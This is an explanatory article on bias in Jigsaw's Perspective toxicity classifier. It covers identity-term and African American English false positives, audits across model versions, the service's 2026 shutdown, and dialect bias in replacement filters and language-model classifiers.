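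The difference can be large. Suppose a comment with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being toxic in that balanced dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. Only 7.6% of comments in Yue's Civil Comments sample are toxic. Adjusting for this lower rate multiplies the odds by 0.076/0.924 and lowers the chance to about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in their survey. Participants said that only about half of the comments scoring 0.9 or higher on Perspective were toxic. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. Some mismatch was likely because the survey used divisive comments and left the definition of toxicity open.

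Jigsaw could still have trained on shares and then rescaled the scores, which would change what a score of 0.8 means without changing which comments rank highest.

### Identity terms

A naively trained model scored the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 for toxicity, according to a Jigsaw presentation. Jigsaw had checked before launch that its raters' labels were accurate, but users still found the problem. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that a second audit traced it to the choice of comments. Most training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, and raters had labelled them correctly, but the data contained too few harmless comments with the same words.

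Soft labels can do little to correct for training data in which an identity term appears mostly in attacks. Suppose 100 training comments contain "gay". Eighty are attacks that 90% of raters call toxic, and 20 are harmless comments that 10% call toxic. A classifier that relies only on the word learns a score of 0.74 from soft labels and 0.80 from majority labels. Adding 300 harmless passages that contain the word, all labelled non-toxic, lowers the scores to about 0.19 and 0.20.

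Jigsaw chose the second remedy. Rieder and Skop report that its developers listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them, on the assumption that published articles are not toxic. They added enough to make the proportion of toxic text for each term match that of the whole dataset. This helps only with terms on the list. Borkan and colleagues measured a large improvement for "gay" on template sentences, but *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that identity-term scores from the API at that time were still very similar to those from August 2017. Both results can be right, because Borkan's AUC measures depend on how sentences rank, and a harmless sentence's score can stay high even as the number of toxic sentences ranked above it grows.

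The problem also appeared in other languages. Lees and colleagues tested their multilingual model on about two million template sentences. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, so about half the time or more, a harmless sentence containing the word scored at least as high as a toxic sentence without it.

### African American English

In their 2019 paper on dialect, Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective on pairs of phrases with similar meanings. An AAE greeting scored 90% for toxicity and its standard English equivalent 7%. At 70%, a threshold Jigsaw suggested to researchers studying harassment, only the AAE greeting would be flagged. But it contains the "-a" spelling of the n-word, so the pair shows how Perspective treated a friendly use of a reclaimed slur and reveals little about AAE grammar.

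In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and other tools on YouTube comments, tweets and transcripts of speech, controlling for grammar, types of vocabulary and subject. Most of the tools were biased against African American English (AAE) in most settings. Heavy use of AAE expressions could raise toxicity scores substantially even when speakers were discussing nearly the same subject.

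*Annotators with Attitudes* compares Perspective's scores with the ratings of people who hold different beliefs. For anti-Black posts, the scores matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than those of annotators with less racist beliefs. Annotators with more racist beliefs saw less racism in such posts, so Perspective may have missed abuse aimed at Black people. The match doesn't prove that people with racist beliefs labelled the training data, because a model that reacts mainly to slurs and swearwords could produce the same result by giving low scores to politely worded racism.

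Hartmann and colleagues cite further audits in which Perspective flagged AAE, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often and missed hate against marginalised groups, especially when recognising it required background knowledge.

### What the audits imply about soft labels

If Jigsaw trained Perspective throughout on the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, then these soft labels did not prevent dialect bias. We don't know whether they reduced it, because nobody has an otherwise identical version of Perspective trained on majority labels.

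The annotator pool is one possible cause, but Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of the raters' demographics. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, when Jigsaw released the individual ratings behind Civil Comments, it suggested that weighting raters by expertise or background could improve accuracy, but left this to future work. The early crowdworkers had to pass a test on comments with "correct" answers, which may have excluded people who read some comments differently from Jigsaw's staff.

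The raters also judged comments without the surrounding conversation, and they may not have known a comment's likely dialect. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, knowing the likely dialect changed annotators' labels. The choice of training comments could have caused dialect bias too, as it did for identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's over-flagging of AAE but cannot tell which of these factors caused it.

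Updates to the model also make audits from different years harder to compare, since the audits may have tested different versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

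Changing the model can also greatly alter the gaps between groups. Lees and colleagues compared models' accuracy on Civil Comments posts that mentioned any of eight identity groups. A small language model with ordinary training averaged 92.2% overall but only 56.0% on its worst group. GroupDRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Jigsaw's new model reached 82.6% on its worst group without GroupDRO or a similar technique, and 94.2% overall. Lees and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that its size and extensive earlier training on other comments may have helped. A later version of Perspective could therefore have become fairer or less fair even if Jigsaw counted annotators' votes the same way.

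Researchers could still make the missing comparison with Civil Comments, which includes individual ratings from almost 9,000 people. They could train one model on the share of annotators who rated each comment toxic and an identical model on the majority label, then compare their false positives on comments in African American English (AAE). As with the *Social Bias Frames* data, they would need a dialect classifier and new labels from AAE speakers, because the dataset's identity columns record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it.

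### What research loses when Perspective closes

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it will not help users migrate directly to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it as a classifier, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter text for training language models, 61 used it to evaluate those models, and 18 were general critiques. After Perspective's closure, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. As a partial remedy, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

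Researchers will be able to use the archive for some further work on bias, such as sorting the texts by dialect and comparing their scores with human labels. They won't be able to change one word in a sentence and see how the score changes, which is the most direct way to separate dialect from content. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, which would allow both kinds of analysis.

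Perspective's errors may also outlast the service. Developers who used it to filter training text would have removed a disproportionate amount of AAE, leaving their language models with fewer ordinary examples of the dialect. Some of those models may now classify posts in Perspective's place.

### Dialect bias in the replacements

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data released for Jigsaw's competitions. *How AI Fails* tested toxic-bert, a model from the same developer, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Differences in the texts' content may explain part of this gap, but false positives were also more common on AAE.

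Filters that developers now use with AI systems can overestimate the toxicity of harmless prompts in dialect or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compares 4,616 prompts for image generators in standard American English with versions in five other dialects, including AAE. One filter, NSFW-T, scored harmless AAE prompts as much more toxic than the standard versions. OpenAI's Moderation API missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, so making it more lenient towards AAE would worsen its main error. The dialect versions are translations rather than prompts that speakers of those dialects wrote, and image prompts differ from social media posts, so the gaps may differ in size when filters moderate conversations.

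The 2026 study of 19 models found that general language models share the dialect bias. Yue found that they also over-flag comments containing "you", an error that could affect everyday conversation in any dialect. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments that contained no form of "you", but 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The model flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". All seven language models Yue tested over-flagged comments with "you", even when each was set to flag only as many comments as the human raters had.

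Yue did not measure dialect, but the invented reply "boy shut up, you a mess" both addresses someone directly and uses African American English. A model could over-flag it for either feature or for both. Researchers testing for dialect bias should therefore compare posts with similar amounts of direct address.

Overall agreement with human labels would not reveal either error. In Yue's comparison, Haiku's ratings agreed with human labels better than Google's Gemma's did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's ratings wrongly showed comments becoming more toxic deeper in a thread, while Gemma's reproduced the slight decline in the human labels. Yue proves that errors equally common at every position in a thread can only shrink such a trend, so only errors that vary with position can create or reverse one.

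The same reasoning applies to dialect. Suppose 10% of AAE comments and 6% of others are abusive, and a model catches 60% of the abuse and flags 10% of the harmless comments in each group. It will flag 15% of AAE comments and 13% of others, a difference of 2 percentage points when the real difference is 4. If it instead flags 20% of harmless AAE comments, it will flag 24% of all AAE comments, and the difference grows to 11 points. When AAE makes up 5% of the comments, these extra errors affect less than half a percent of the total and hardly change overall agreement.

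Yue proposes having people label a random sample drawn with known probabilities and using their labels to correct the model's estimates. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. A platform could audit dialect bias in the same way, with raters who understand AAE.
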